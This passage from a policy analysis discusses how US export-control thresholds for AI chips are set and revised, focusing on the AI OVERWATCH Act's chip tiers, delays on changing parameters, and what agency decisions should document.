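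**Legislation** is the hardest to reverse, because a number in a statute stays there until Congress votes to change it, unless the statute lets someone else do so. Congress has set conditions on computer limits before, in the defence authorization act for the 1998 fiscal year. A speaker at a later U.S. Senate hearing said Congress wanted to be involved because it worried about countries using American computers to improve their nuclear weapons and passing technology on to others.

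### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act combines statutory rules with limited agency discretion. The Senate version and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) both sort data-centre chips into two tiers.

"Covered" chips need a licence for China and other countries of concern. This tier includes everything in category 3A090, chips that reach the bandwidth limits of April 2025, and products "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those in 3A090. Commerce would have to send each proposed licence to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it, with an assessment of how the sale would affect America's lead in AI. The House text would also let Congress block a sale by joint resolution, which the President could veto.

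"Restricted" chips are the part of the covered tier for which Commerce would have to refuse every licence. A chip falls into this tier if it meets any of these conditions:

- a TPP of 21,000 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 21 or more
- a first sale after 1 January 2026 and a TPP or density at the older 3A090 levels, such as a TPP of 4,800

The H200 avoids all three, with a TPP of 15,832, a density of 19.4 and a launch in 2024. The condition on new chips makes it harder to design a product with a TPP just below 21,000, but it can also produce odd results. If Nvidia released a slower H100 for China in 2027, with a TPP of 13,000, Commerce would have to refuse a licence for it but could still approve the faster H200.

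Commerce could not add or change a technical parameter until 24 months after sending Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". It would then have to consult Congress for at least 30 days, show that the change would not harm national security, and win a majority vote of the Operating Committee for Export Policy, which represents the departments that review licences. The House text sets no deadline for the strategy, but Commerce would have to refuse all licences for covered chips until 14 days after submitting it. An administration that wants to sell chips therefore has a strong reason to finish the strategy quickly.

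If the Act became law in December 2026 and Commerce submitted the strategy six months later, the earliest change would come in June 2029. If the trend of 62 per cent a year continued, chips would do about five times as much arithmetic by then as in January 2026. The limit for new chips would still be at the level of the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020.

The wait would delay loosening the rule much more than tightening it. Commerce can refuse a licence for any covered chip, and because the covered tier includes bandwidth limits, a successor to the H20 would almost certainly be in it. BIS also appears free to extend this tier by rewriting category 3A090, since the Act refers to that category without tying it to a date. But BIS couldn't move a chip out of the restricted tier, however ordinary the chip had become.

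The Act freezes the formulas for TPP and performance density as they stood on 1 January 2026. The power to change parameters doesn't clearly extend to those formulas, so BIS might be unable to settle how the Act should treat analogue or hard-wired chips. The Act excludes "central processing units", which resolves the problem CSET found with Intel's server processors, but it doesn't define that term.

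It is uncertain whether the final Act will keep the 24-month wait. On 4 December 2026, Eastland reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to put the Act into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Congressional leaders had not yet published the final text. Eastland says the Act would block Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, while *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says the updated Act would ban the most advanced chips permanently. Both could be right if the ban has no end date but negotiators shortened the wait before Commerce can move the line to 18 months. Anyone who relies on the Act should check this clause in the published bill first.

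### Predictability against speed

Manufacturers want limits to stay the same for years, because chips take years to design and a sudden change can make finished stock unsaleable, as happened with the H20 in 2025. Opponents of the AI OVERWATCH Act object more broadly to the burden on the industry, and a Townhall columnist wants Congress to pass the defence bill without any chip measures.

But manufacturers can design around a limit they can predict. Nvidia could fit the H20 within 32 points of a TPP limit because it knew exactly where the limit was and expected it to stay there. If officials often moved the limit without warning, a manufacturer would have to leave a wider margin or give up on special versions. Frequent changes would also burden honest exporters, including those whose products were never the target.

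An agency should treat ordinary progress differently from products designed around a rule. Ordinary progress is gradual and roughly predictable, so the agency can adjust the rule on published dates and lose little by waiting. A product designed around the rule can appear at any time and sell in large numbers within months, so the agency also needs the power to add a missing measure quickly, as it could have done for memory bandwidth in early 2024. It could limit the damage to manufacturers by publishing the new measure in a regulation instead of in private letters, and by naming the product that exposed the gap.

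Supporters of the current limits can fairly reply that an imperfect threshold may still be useful. No single set of figures ranks all chips correctly, and a government that waited for one would control nothing in the meantime. Every chip that Nvidia designed to comply with a rule was worse than the original in some respect. A buyer needs almost seven H20s to match one H100's peak arithmetic rate, and has to pay for, house and power all of them. Where the threshold only triggers a licence application, covering a harmless chip by mistake also imposes only a modest burden.

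A threshold's effect depends on what buyers lose by staying below it. The H20 has 85 per cent less arithmetic performance than the H100, so the 2023 rule still made training harder even though it did not limit memory. The 2022 rule achieved much less because the H800 kept the H100's full TPP and lost just over half of its link speed. By 2000, according to GAO, buyers could get around the supercomputer limits by linking ordinary machines. An official can test a current rule by comparing the best uncontrolled chip with the best controlled one on the task the rule is meant to hinder. If the uncontrolled chip is nearly as good and buyers can get enough of them, the threshold is no longer effective.

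Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any such gap will last. They point to Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to keep the technology from the United States and continental Europe. But they accept that controls make chips harder and more expensive to get in the short term. That may be enough for officials who mainly want to delay a rival by a few years.

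### What a written decision should record

GAO could criticise the 2002 increase because the government had written down its reasons. When the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, outsiders had to piece together even the limits from what Nvidia and Intel disclosed. A decision that others can check and reopen should record:

- **The exact product**, including the version and the date of the data sheet. The B300 and the GB300 differ by 11 per cent in TPP.
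- **The purpose of the limit** and the task it is meant to affect, such as training large models or serving many users.
- **The reference chip** and the reason for choosing it. If it is a rival's chip, the record should give the range of production estimates, even if the intelligence behind them stays secret.
- **Every specification used**, with its number format, whether it is dense or sparse, how many dies it covers and how the analyst calculated the result.
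- **Any benchmark result**, with the model, software version, number of chips, speed per user and date.
- **The strengths that the rule doesn't count.** For the H20, this entry would have been memory bandwidth.
- **The figures that could reverse the decision**, and by how much they would have to change. The MI325X, for example, would exceed the TPP limit if its clock ran 0.4 per cent faster.
- **The conditions for reopening it**, including who may ask, the date of the next review and the events that would bring it forward, such as a new chip just below the line.
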